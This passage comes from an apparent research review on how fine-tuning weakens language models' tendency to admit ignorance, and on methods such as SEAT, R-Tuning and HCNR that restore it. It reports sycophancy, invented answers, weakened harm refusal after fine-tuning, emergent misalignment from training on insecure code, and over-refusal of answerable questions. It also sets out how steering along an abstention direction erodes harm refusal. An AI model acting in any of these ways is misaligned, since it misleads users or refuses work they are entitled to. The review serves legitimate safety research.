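PRR = (area for the score − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order).

A score that ranks answers perfectly has a PRR of 1, and one that ranks them no better than chance has a PRR of 0. PRR depends only on the order of the answers, so it does not measure calibration in the strict sense. If fine-tuning raised a model's confidence from 60% to 90% on its weaker answers and from 70% to 95% on its stronger ones, without improving any of them, PRR would stay the same.

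PRR fell in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, and rose in 104. The study concludes that calibration shifts unpredictably. However, these counts may be misleading, because the study apparently did not reverse the entropy scores. High entropy means low confidence, so after reversal, PRR for average token entropy should rise or fall together with PRR for average token probability. Instead, the two moved in opposite directions by similar amounts in almost every pair of results. For BART, a small language model, PRR on reading comprehension rose by 0.63 for probability and fell by 0.64 for entropy. If the entropy scores were not reversed, the counts would split nearly evenly whatever fine-tuning did. By average token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, perhaps because some of the models could not yet do the tasks before training.

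One example from the study still shows how fine-tuning can make confidence scores misleading. Before fine-tuning, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike twice in the same place, with a confidence score of 0.39. Afterwards it said that this never happens, with a score of 0.70. An operator might try to make up for lost abstention by hiding answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. A threshold of 0.5, chosen before fine-tuning, would have hidden the right answer and shown the wrong one.

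### Use of supplied documents

Many companies put relevant documents into the prompt so that a model does not have to rely on memory, but this only helps if the model uses them. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, tested this by hiding a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asking about it. They compared eight pre-trained models with the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions, and most of the instruction-tuned versions made more errors.

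Much of the loss depended on the chat template. Llama-2-13B-Chat reproduced 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. The models also attended less to the user's text when the template was used. They could therefore still find the sentence after training, but the template partly suppressed this ability.

Wang and colleagues trace this to training examples whose answers the model can already produce without using the prompt. By their measure, only 10% to 23% of the instructions in three popular datasets depended strongly on the supplied text. When they trained a pre-trained Llama 2 7B themselves, the model found 34% of the key words after training on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 98.5% after training on the UltraChat dataset.

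These experiments cover the step from a pre-trained model to an assistant, not further fine-tuning of an aligned model. The hidden sentence was always present, so the test did not measure whether a model would admit that a document lacks the answer. Wang and colleagues had removed refusals from two of their three training sets to keep the models from declining too often, so the models trained on those two sets would have been good candidates for an abstention test.

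### Character traits and emergent misalignment

Some researchers study alignment through traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of accuracy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured how strongly examples from each training stage align with a direction for sycophancy in a model's activations. Supervised examples were about as sycophantic as preference data, which scored higher for only one model, OLMo 3. Supervised fine-tuning could therefore make a model more sycophantic without any training on human preferences, which people often blame for the trait. But the study examines data that developers used to build assistants, so it does not show that harmless fine-tuning makes a finished assistant more sycophantic.

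Hallucination can also count as a trait. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) lists instructions that bring out traits in a model, including sycophancy and hallucination. One of the hallucination instructions tells the model to make up a plausible answer when it does not know something, which is the same behavior as lost abstention. Another asks for specific details even if the model has to invent them, which would also affect answers to questions it can partly answer. A single score for this trait would therefore mix lost abstention with embellishment.

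In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code can make it misaligned in many unrelated situations, a broader change called emergent misalignment. Their training data were themselves harmful, so the result is not evidence about how training on a company's contracts or customer records would affect a model. Goel and colleagues draw this distinction for their own result, in which nothing in the training data violated anyone's privacy.

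### Whether harm refusal and abstention share a mechanism

If a model used the same internal direction to decline harmful requests and to admit ignorance, fine-tuning that weakened one behavior would probably weaken the other. Four recent studies compare the directions for the two behaviors, and all find that they overlap but are not identical.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the most carefully matched comparison of knowledge-based and safety-based refusals in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four similar requests. In one set, for example, one request might ask for the phone number of someone who does not exist, and another for that of a real private person. The other two are versions of these requests that a model should answer. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the activations for the answerable version from those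 for the version the model should refuse, which gave a direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models, measured at the layer where they agreed most.

Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto their common direction, the line midway between them. This adds no new evidence, because it follows from the cosine c:

projection onto the common direction = √((1 + c) / 2).

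The formula gives 0.92 when c is 0.70 and 0.95 when c is 0.79. Even two unrelated directions, for which c is 0, would have a projection of 0.71.

Son and colleagues trained a probe to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and it was 80% to 86% accurate at separating unknown questions from answerable ones. A probe trained on unknown and answerable questions was only 58% to 63% accurate at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, where chance is 50%. They conclude that a shared component first produces the decision to refuse, and the model's last layers then determine the reason. In their view, harm refusal relies more on the shared component, while abstention relies more on a separate assessment of whether the model can answer.

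Two directions can overlap without affecting each other in practice, so other researchers intervened on them to check. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, derived an abstention direction from three kinds of harmless but unanswerable questions. Its cosine similarity to a harm-refusal direction ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 across three models. Strengthening the abstention direction made the models' replies cite a lack of information, while strengthening the harm-refusal direction made them cite safety.

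Suppressing abstention nevertheless weakened harm refusal substantially in all three models. When Lim and colleagues removed what the two directions share, the side effect shrank in two models but persisted in all three, so geometric overlap does not fully explain it. They suggest that the abstention direction may represent a general tendency to hold back, since strengthening it also made models evasive in open-ended conversation.

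Itai and colleagues found similar side effects in Qwen3-4B. Steering with the direction for ambiguous questions, questions about invented things or harmful requests also changed how often the model declined the other two. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven groups of refusals. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for requests beyond a model's abilities, but steering along any of the directions had much the same effect on behavior.

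A simple calculation shows how overlap between the abstention and harm-refusal directions could matter, although fine-tuning is not the same as steering. Suppose fine-tuning moves a model's activations 4 units against the abstention direction. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.7, the activations also move 2.8 units against the harm-refusal direction. If the cosine is 0.25, they move only 1 unit. A model that had refused a harmful request with a margin of 3 units would still refuse it in both cases, but with a margin of only 0.2 units in the first. Abstention could therefore disappear first even if the two behaviors shared most of their mechanism, because aligned models tend to refuse harmful requests more firmly than they admit ignorance.

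### Which losses occur in the same models

None of these studies measured the loss of abstention and the loss of harm refusal in the same fine-tuned models. Son and colleagues trained both behaviors into the same models. Teaching harm refusal before abstention made the models much worse at answering ordinary questions, but teaching abstention first did not. This shows that the two behaviors can interfere with each other during training, but it doesn't show that models lose them together.

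In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on commonsense questions and measured both harm refusal and truthfulness. They measured refusal with AdvBench and StrongReject, two sets of harmful requests, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions.

| Measure | Starting model | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
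|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies, AdvBench | 0.8% | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| Unsafe replies, StrongReject | 0.3% | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| Correct choices, TruthfulQA | 34.8% | 34.6% | 33.2% |

After full fine-tuning, unsafe replies became far more common while truthfulness hardly changed. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the loss of refusal to attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) that contribute both to giving false answers and to refusing harmful requests. Training that suppresses the false answers would then also weaken refusal. The TruthfulQA results give this explanation little support, because suppressing false answers should have raised the score.

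The experiment also provides little evidence about abstention, because TruthfulQA, as used here, is a multiple-choice test with no credit for admitting ignorance. Mahmoud and colleagues define hallucination as a false answer from a model that has the correct facts, which excludes questions whose answers the model never learned.

Comparing separate studies suggests that fine-tuning can weaken a model's abstention without weakening its harm refusal. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept its harm refusal after Cao and colleagues trained it on medical exam questions. After Shi and colleagues trained the same model on a different set of medical questions, it abstained on only about a third of questions about invented things. But the comparison is weak evidence, because Shi and colleagues did not tabulate the model's abstention rate before training and the two studies trained it differently.

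Such a difference could arise because training on a medical question that the starting model would have declined to answer directly trains it against abstaining, while no medical exam question directly trains it against refusing harmful requests. Fine-tuning on invented facts would be an intermediate case, because it suppresses apologies on every training question and the model may use the same opening words to decline harmful requests. If the shared component matters, models trained on PISTOL's contracts should also comply with more harmful requests.

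Cao and colleagues' design would suit a joint test of refusal and abstention, because their 138 versions lost such different amounts of refusal. Researchers could repeat the training and ask each version questions that its starting model declined for lack of knowledge. If one mechanism accounts for both losses, the versions that comply most should abstain least, and those trained on GSM8K or MedQA should mostly still admit ignorance. If training on answered questions is enough to remove abstention, then abstention should fall sharply in the GSM8K and MedQA versions too.

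The table lists what researchers have measured so far. It includes factual forgetting for comparison because Pletenev and colleagues measured it together with abstention.

| Property | Evidence | Other properties tested in the same models | Abstention measured alongside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm refusal | Cao and colleagues: compliance up by at least 10 points in 84 of 138 versions | none | no |
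| Truthfulness | Mahmoud and colleagues: almost unchanged after full fine-tuning | harm refusal, which weakened | no |
| Discretion with private information | Goel and colleagues: accuracy down by 17% to 24% after two of three datasets | refusal of malicious tasks, which changed by at most 2% | no |
| Ranking of answers by confidence | *Confident in a Confidence Score*: changes in both directions, with doubtful counts | none | no |
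| Use of supplied documents | Wang and colleagues: worse in most assistants than in their pre-trained versions | none | no |
| Sycophancy | *Don't Blame The Preferences*: present in supervised training data, with no test of harmless fine-tuning | none | no |
| Broad misalignment | Betley and colleagues: appears after training on insecure code, which is not harmless data | not applicable | no |
| Recall of known facts | Pletenev and colleagues: some facts lost after training on new ones | none | yes, and it collapsed |

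## Keeping or restoring abstention

To keep a fine-tuned model admitting ignorance, developers can limit how training changes it, alter the training data, or repair the model afterwards. The model must also learn the new material and still answer the questions it could answer before. Several published methods do poorly at preserving those earlier answers.

Kaplan and colleagues' two remedies for forgetting, self-distillation and attention-only training, are not among the methods below because their study did not test abstention.

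### Constraining the update

Shen and colleagues designed SEAT (sparse entity-aware tuning) for aligned models that have to learn new facts. The developer needs only the starting model and the fine-tuning data, without any separate examples of "I don't know". The method has three steps:

1. Freeze a random 80% of the model's parameters.
2. Copy every training example, replacing the name of its subject with an invented name of the same type.
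3. Train the other 20% of the parameters on the original examples, with a penalty for departing from the starting model's predictions on the copies.

The quantity that training minimises is

loss = L_FT + α · E[KL(p_start(y | x̃) ‖ p_SEAT(y | x̃))],

where L_FT is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, x̃ is a copy with an invented name, E is the average over all the copies, and α is the weight of the penalty, which Shen and colleagues set to 1.

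Suppose a training example contains a question about the address of a company called Wnzatj SAS, and its copy replaces that name with another random one. The starting model would respond to the copy with an apology that it has no information. Giving the address when asked about Wnzatj SAS lowers the first term of the loss, and giving the apology when asked about the other company lowers the second. A general habit of answering questions about contracts would lower the first term but raise the second, so the model has to learn which company the address belongs to.

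The penalty is large enough to matter. The complete reversal in the earlier example has a KL divergence of about 1.76. With a weight of 1, this adds as much to the loss as giving the correct token a probability of only 17%.

The next table shows how much each part of SEAT contributes when Llama3-8B-Instruct learns PISTOL's invented contracts. The human judges scored replies to the 187 questions about invented concepts. The embedding scores come from the first version of the study and measure abstention on TOFU's invented authors. In practice, the highest possible embedding score is about 0.65, and scores below 0.5 usually mean the model did not abstain.

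| Training method | Human judges, invented concepts | Embedding score, invented authors |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.000 | 0.397 |
| Full fine-tuning with the penalty | 0.630 | 0.324 |
| Frozen parameters without the penalty | 0.806 | 0.421 |
| SEAT | 0.954 | 0.603 |

On the invented concepts, freezing parameters or adding the penalty was enough on its own to preserve most of the abstention. Neither made much difference alone on the invented authors, whose questions contain fewer cues, but the combination worked. When asked for the delivery address in an unfamiliar contract, a model trained with frozen parameters but no penalty answered "34, Rue Pasteur, Brussels, Belgium", while the SEAT model replied that it had no information about the contract.

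Shen and colleagues explain the benefit of freezing by proving that, at the same learning rate, a training step on some of the parameters is never longer than a step on all of them. This gives an equal or tighter limit on how far the activations can move. But in their experiments, the learning rate with frozen parameters was twice as high as in full fine-tuning for Llama and three times as high for Qwen. If the random 20% of parameters being trained account for 20% of the squared length of a full step, Llama's steps were about 0.89 times as long as in full fine-tuning (2 · √0.2), and Qwen's were about 1.34 times as long. Shorter steps therefore cannot fully explain why SEAT worked on both models.

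Without the penalty, abstention was 0.806 when the researchers froze random parameters and 0.905 when they froze the ones most important for abstention, though they identified these using the same 187 questions. With the penalty, abstention was about 0.95 however they chose the parameters.

SEAT did much better than the existing methods in the comparison. One of these, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalizes changes to the parameters that matter most for an earlier behavior, in this case declining unfamiliar questions. According to Shen and colleagues, abstention fell below 5% with LoRA, CLoRA, EWC and R-Tuning after training on contracts or news, and below 20% after training on invented authors. Their detailed scores include at least one exception, the 26.7% reported earlier for CLoRA after training on news.

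Experience replay came closest to SEAT. It mixes questions that the starting model declined into the new training data, at a ratio of one to one. Abstention was about 0.8 after training on contracts but below 0.5 after training on data about invented authors. Rehearsal, a similar method in Shi and colleagues' study, raised abstention by making the model refuse almost everything, so high abstention scores for replay should be checked by also testing the model on answerable questions.

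Shen and colleagues did make this check for SEAT. Across models and datasets, the fine-tuned models still correctly answered 99.1% of a set of easy factual questions, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. Such questions would not reveal over-refusal on less familiar facts. The Llama model's accuracy on TriviaQA is more reassuring because it rose from 51.0% to 57.6%, which is unlikely for a model that had started refusing ordinary questions.

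Models trained with SEAT also learned the new material almost perfectly. The method needs more memory and time than ordinary fine-tuning because of the renamed copies, and developers have to tune the share of frozen parameters. It is designed for training examples that are each about something with a name, so a developer who trains a model on mathematics problems or a writing style would have nothing obvious to replace.

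### R-Tuning

Other researchers change the training examples rather than the training procedure. Most of their experiments start from models that have only been pre-trained, so they show whether a model can learn to abstain during fine-tuning, not whether it keeps an existing tendency to abstain.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) first had a model answer every training question once. It labeled a question certain if the model's answer matched the correct one, and uncertain otherwise. It then added two things after the correct answer in each training example: a question asking whether the model had answered accurately from its internal knowledge, and the reply "I am sure" for certain questions or "I am unsure" for uncertain ones.

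The trained model first answers the question. The software then adds the question about certainty, and the model completes "I am" with "sure" or "unsure". A second version of the method sorts the questions without needing correct answers. It samples ten answers to each question, measures how much they vary, and labels the half of the questions with the most variation as uncertain.

On three sets of unanswerable questions, models trained with R-Tuning declined to answer between 87% and 99% of the time. Models given ordinary fine-tuning declined between 1% and 35% of the time, even though the prompt said they could refuse. Answerable questions are a serious problem for R-Tuning, but Zhang and colleagues did not report how often the models refused the matching answerable questions.

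### Why R-Tuning failed in the comparison with SEAT

Shen and colleagues do not explain why R-Tuning failed to preserve abstention in their test, but their appendix describes two features of the set-up that could account for it.

R-Tuning puts the expression of uncertainty after the answer. When a question asks for the address of an unfamiliar contract, the training example still begins with the correct address, then adds that the model is unsure. Training therefore discourages opening with an apology for not knowing just as strongly as ordinary fine-tuning does. The models Zhang and colleagues used had no alignment training, so they had no tendency to apologise that fine-tuning could remove.

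The scoring may also have put R-Tuning at a disadvantage. Shen and colleagues' judges had to reject partial guesses, so a reply such as "953 Aupudl Street. I am unsure" would probably fail, even though it would mislead a user less than the address alone. If the researchers did not add the question about certainty at test time, the models may not have expressed any uncertainty.

Both explanations are inferences. Testing them would require scoring the answer and the statement of certainty separately.

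### Weighting examples by what the model knows

A single attempt is a crude test of knowledge. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), by researchers at NAVER Cloud and two Korean universities, replaces it with a score based on five attempts. The researchers put each training question to the model with five different sets of worked examples, and another language model judged the answers:

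knowledge score = correct answers / 5

training weight = (5 · knowledge score + 1) / 6.

A question the model always answers correctly has a weight of 1, and one it never answers correctly has a weight of 1/6. For questions the model never answers correctly, the researchers also added a special token meaning "I don't know" after the correct answer. These questions made up about 48% of the training questions in HaluEval, a general-knowledge dataset, but only about 19% of the total training weight.

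The researchers compared the method with R-Tuning on Llama 3.2-3B, using the same special token for both. The table shows how often each model flagged its answers with that token.

| Test set | Correct answers flagged, R-Tuning | Correct answers flagged, weighted | Wrong answers flagged, R-Tuning | Wrong answers flagged, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general knowledge) | 50% | 11% | 90% | 56% |
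| MedQA (medicine) | 75% | 22% | 90% | 51% |
| SciQ (science) | 44% | 4% | 74% | 22% |

The weighted model raises far fewer false alarms but misses many more wrong answers, flagging only about one in five on SciQ. Its accuracy is also slightly lower than after ordinary fine-tuning (29.8% versus 31.0% on HaluEval).

The paper combines these effects in one score, called nAUPC. Let A be the share of all questions that the model answers correctly but flags, B the share it answers wrongly and flags, and C the share it answers correctly without a flag. The score then works out to

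nAUPC = 100 · (C² + C · (B − A)/2 − A · B/3).

A model that never flags anything scores 100 · C². The paper does not give this score for ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy figures imply 9.6 on HaluEval, 4.2 on MedQA and 39.3 on SciQ. The weighted model scored 11.3, 4.3 and 38.1. So by the paper's own measure, HaluEval was the only one of the three test sets where the weighted model was clearly better than a model that never admits ignorance.

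The token comes at the end of the reply because accuracy on HaluEval fell from 29.8% to 21.2% when the researchers replaced the whole answer with it. This placement also lets the model consider its own answer before deciding whether to flag it. But the user still sees the invented answer unless the software hides flagged replies.

The flagging transferred unevenly to other kinds of question. On NEC, the weighted model flagged 67% of the questions about invented things and 50% of those about real ones. On SelfAware, it flagged only 16% of the questions that nobody can answer, but 42% of the answerable ones. This may be because the training flagged only facts the model lacked, which did little to link the token to questions that have no answer. Some of the flags on answerable questions were appropriate, because a model this small gets many of those questions wrong.

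### Removing what the model does not know

Becker and colleagues go further and delete unknown facts from the training answers. Their experiment with known and unknown claims, described earlier, used data from a procedure they call Recall Rewrite:

1. Split each training answer into separate claims.
2. Write five questions about each factual claim, and sample two answers to each question from the pre-trained model.
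3. Count the claim as known if at least two of the questions produce an answer that supports it, and no more than two produce an answer that contradicts it.
4. Rewrite the training answer without the unknown claims, or replace it with a refusal if too little is left.

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did every step except answering the questions. About 79% of the factual claims passed the test for Qwen3-4B-Base. After fine-tuning on the rewritten data, the model declined to write 252 of 500 biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning on the original data. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported rose from 36% to 56%. The model made fewer false claims partly because it wrote much less, and the number of supported claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561.

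On UnknownBench, Becker and colleagues used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so their precision and recall figures give the refusal rates directly.

| Test set | Unanswerable refused, ordinary | Answerable refused, ordinary | Unanswerable refused, Recall Rewrite | Answerable refused, Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57% | 12% | 64% | 23% |
| NEC | 44% | 12% | 66% | 27% |
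| RefuNQ | 51% | 24% | 79% | 47% |

The refusal gap grew by 8 percentage points on NEC and 5 on RefuNQ, but shrank by 4 on FalseQA. F1 rose on all three, which again makes the improvement look more consistent than it was. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of the refused prompts asked for creative writing that required few facts.

A simpler way to avoid training a model on facts it doesn't know is to train it on answers it wrote itself. Becker and colleagues tested FLAME, an existing method of this kind, and found no improvement; 34% of the claims in the biographies were supported. A pre-trained model's own answers contain invented facts, so training on them can reinforce the problem. Checking the answers against Wikipedia before training raised the figure to 42%, still well below Recall Rewrite's.

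Recall Rewrite takes a lot of computation, because it samples ten answers for every factual claim and checks each one. It also cannot help a company that fine-tunes a model to teach it new facts. The starting model cannot answer questions about PISTOL's contracts, for example, so the procedure would delete everything the company wanted to teach. Recall Rewrite suits developers who want to teach a style, a format or general helpfulness.

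### Restoring selected neurons

A developer who already has a damaged model may prefer to repair it. Shi and colleagues' method, honesty-critical neurons restoration (HCNR), is based on their view that the internal signal of ignorance survives fine-tuning. A "neuron" here is one row of a weight matrix. HCNR changes the model's parameters directly, without further training. The developer needs the model from before and after fine-tuning, 128 examples of appropriate answers and abstentions, and 128 examples of the new task.

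1. Measure how important each neuron is for honesty (s_hon) and for the task (s_task), using the average squared gradient of the loss on each set of examples.
2. Rank the neurons in each layer by s_hon · log(s_hon / s_task), and select the top half.
3. Of all the layers, choose the 40% in which fine-tuning moved the selected neurons furthest relative to their original size.
4. Reset the selected neurons in those layers, about 20% of the model's parameters, to their values in the starting model.
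5. Adjust the reset neurons so that each layer's output on the honesty examples stays close to the starting model's.

The ranking favors neurons that matter for honesty but not for the task. With natural logarithms, a neuron with an importance of 4 for honesty scores about 5.5 if its importance for the task is 1, and zero if its importance for the task is also 4.

The importance measure is justified by assuming that fine-tuning moves parameters in no consistent direction. This is doubtful for abstention, since every example in ordinary fine-tuning data trains the model away from apologizing. The measure may still work in practice, and the experiments offer some support for it.

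The next table compares HCNR with three forms of retraining, all applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on HotpotQA. "IDK training" is the recovery training on "I don't know" examples described earlier. DPO trains on pairs of replies, one marked as better, and ORPO adds a similar comparison to supervised training. The first six rows give the refusal gap in percentage points.

| | Before repair | IDK training | DPO | ORPO | HCNR |
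|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 23.3 | 20.9 | 25.8 | 23.7 | 17.6 |
| NEC | 13.8 | 8.9 | 14.4 | 24.0 | 35.8 |
| RefuNQ | 17.1 | 32.5 | 40.2 | 45.2 | 38.0 |
| Known-Unknown Questions | 50.1 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 55.9 | 62.0 |
| SelfAware | 51.1 | 50.8 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 59.8 |
| Average | 31.1 | 33.4 | 37.4 | 39.9 | 42.6 |
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 30.7% | 27.1% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 30.3% |
| Examples used | none | 5,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 256 |
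| Time in minutes | none | 9 | 43 | 31 | 4 |

HCNR had the largest average gap, barely reduced accuracy on the task and was the fastest. After fine-tuning on MedMCQA, the average gaps were closer, at 46.2 points for HCNR and 44.0 for ORPO.

On FalseQA, however, HCNR made the model much more reluctant to answer and slightly worse at choosing when to refuse. The refusal gap fell from 23.3 to 17.6 points, although F1 rose from 57% to 68%. By the same calculation as before, refusals rose from about 50% to 89% of the false-premise questions and from 26% to 71% of the answerable ones.

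Choosing which neurons to reset accounts for only about half of HCNR's benefit. When Shi and colleagues reset the same number of random neurons and applied the adjustment in step 5, the average gap rose from 31.1 to 36.3 points, compared with 42.6 for their chosen neurons. Resetting the chosen neurons without the adjustment gave only about 33. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the adjustment, which matches the starting model's outputs on the honesty examples, similar to what SEAT does during training.

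The models that HCNR repaired had lost only part of their abstention. Nobody has shown that it works on a model like Shen and colleagues' fully fine-tuned Llama, which never abstained on the test questions.

### Training on one unanswerable problem

*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) corrects a different failure. Reasoning models often notice in their working that a problem lacks necessary information, then make an assumption and answer anyway. Their example is a problem about a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem never gives the initial rate.

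Li and Gu's method trains a model to behave as it would with a better prompt. They freeze a copy of the model and instruct it, in two sentences, to answer if the question is answerable and to abstain if it is not. The model in training sees only the problem. At each step it writes 32 replies, and training reduces the KL divergence between its predictions and the copy's, averaged over the tokens of each reply. Li and Gu ran ten steps on the payphone problem alone, without telling the model that the problem was unanswerable.

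They then tested three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 744 other questions about mathematics, history and science. Each cell gives the share of answerable questions the model answered correctly, followed by the share of unanswerable ones on which it abstained.

| Version | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 85%, 54% | 91%, 47% | 92%, 48% |
| Released model with the instructions | 83%, 70% | 90%, 75% | 90%, 79% |
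| Trained once on each of 1,120 problems | 85%, 67% | 90%, 77% | 92%, 79% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 84%, 64% | 87%, 86% | 89%, 86% |

In the two larger models, training on one problem raised abstention by nearly 40 points and worked better than both the instructions and the larger training set. In the 4-billion-parameter model, abstention on unanswerable graduate-level science questions nearly tripled, to 72.5%. This model also declined 3.2% of answerable questions, up from 0%, which accounts for nearly all of its lost accuracy.

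The effect depended on the missing information. When Li and Gu restored the one sentence giving the initial rate, training on the otherwise identical problem left abstention at about 46%. Training on five short prompts with no mathematics, each describing a decision without enough information, raised it to 77% on average. The released 4-billion-parameter model still answered in 43% of cases where its working identified a problem with the question, and training reduced this to 4.5%.

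"One example" somewhat understates the training, since the model wrote 320 replies to the payphone problem. Training once on 672 different unanswerable problems gave an overall score of 86.0%, compared with 86.6% for the payphone problem alone. The larger set in the table did worse partly because about two fifths of its problems were answerable, and the model and its copy already agreed on these.

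The improvement depends on which unanswerable problem is used. Li and Gu ranked candidates by how much the model and its copy disagreed on them before training, and the two with the least disagreement brought almost no improvement. The number of training steps also matters, as the smallest model's overall score peaked at 80.4% after four steps and then fell to 73.1%.

The method also requires a model that follows the instruction to abstain, and fine-tuning can remove that ability. When Shi and colleagues put examples of appropriate abstention in the prompt, their model was less selective on all five test sets after training on HotpotQA than before, and its refusal gap on FalseQA fell from 23 points to 7. A prompted copy of that model would make a poor teacher. A developer might use the original model as the teacher, but Li and Gu tested only released models.

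Their unanswerable questions mostly lack necessary information, so the results are little evidence of how models handle facts they never learned. Li and Gu warn that further training on one problem makes models decline more science questions that are difficult but answerable. Mixing unanswerable problems into the data for reinforcement fine-tuning, as described earlier, addresses the failure to abstain during the training itself.

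### Which models the methods were tested on

Researchers have tried these methods only on models that are small by current standards, and have tried half of the methods only on models that had never learned to abstain.

| Method | Model before the method is applied | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| SEAT | aligned | Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| R-Tuning | pre-training only | LLaMA-type models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters |
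| Knowledge weighting | pre-training only | Llama 3.2-3B, Qwen 2.5-3B |
| Recall Rewrite | pre-training only | Qwen3 4B, OLMo 3 7B |
| HCNR | aligned, then fine-tuned on a task | Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| AbstentionOPSD | released reasoning models | Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters |

Larger models may respond differently, but size alone does not seem to make abstention more reliable. When Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models on questions about *Minecraft*, larger models answered more accurately but did not abstain significantly more often when they should have.

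### Over-refusal

One cause of over-refusal is mislabelled training data. R-Tuning labels a question as uncertain after a single wrong answer, so a question the model answers correctly 60% of the time has a 40% chance of being labelled "unsure". The knowledge-weighted method adds its token only after five wrong answers, which would happen about 1% of the time for the same question.

The method used to check a model's answers also affects how often it over-refuses. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It*, exact word matching agreed with human judgement on only 63% of answers to HaluEval questions, while a language model used as a judge agreed on 93%. Exact matching labelled 67% of the training questions as completely unknown, compared with 48% for the judge. Models trained on the exact-match labels then flagged 25% of their correct answers, compared with 11% for models trained on the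 judge's labels. Some of the over-refusal was therefore learned from questions wrongly labelled as unknown.

Better labels helped more than weighting the training examples did. With equal weights, the model flagged 22% of its correct answers on HaluEval, compared with 50% for R-Tuning. Unequal weights reduced this to 11%.

A method can also cause over-refusal by making a model more cautious without helping it tell known questions from unknown ones. HCNR's result on FalseQA fits this description. On NEC and RefuNQ, the repaired model became more selective but still refused roughly 46% and 41% of the answerable questions, respectively. Its accuracy on HotpotQA, the new task, hardly changed, so a developer who tested only that task would not notice the over-refusal.

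Prompts can have the same effect. Thakur and colleagues report how often a model correctly abstains on unanswerable questions and how often it attempts answerable ones. When they used another benchmark's prompt, which restricts models to the supplied documents, the models declined many questions they could have answered.

Developers who mainly want to give a model new facts can avoid fine-tuning by supplying documents with each question. Thakur and colleagues tested this in 40 configurations, each a model with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. Retrieving five passages from the *Minecraft* wiki significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of them. Without the passages, Llama 3.3 70B said that copper horse armor gives eight armor points, when the correct number is four. It abstained when given passages that did not mention the item.

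More searching weakened this benefit. When models could request up to two further rounds of passages, correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations, while average accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Retrieving ten passages instead of five also reduced correct abstention. Related passages can make a model more likely to answer even when none of them contains the missing fact.
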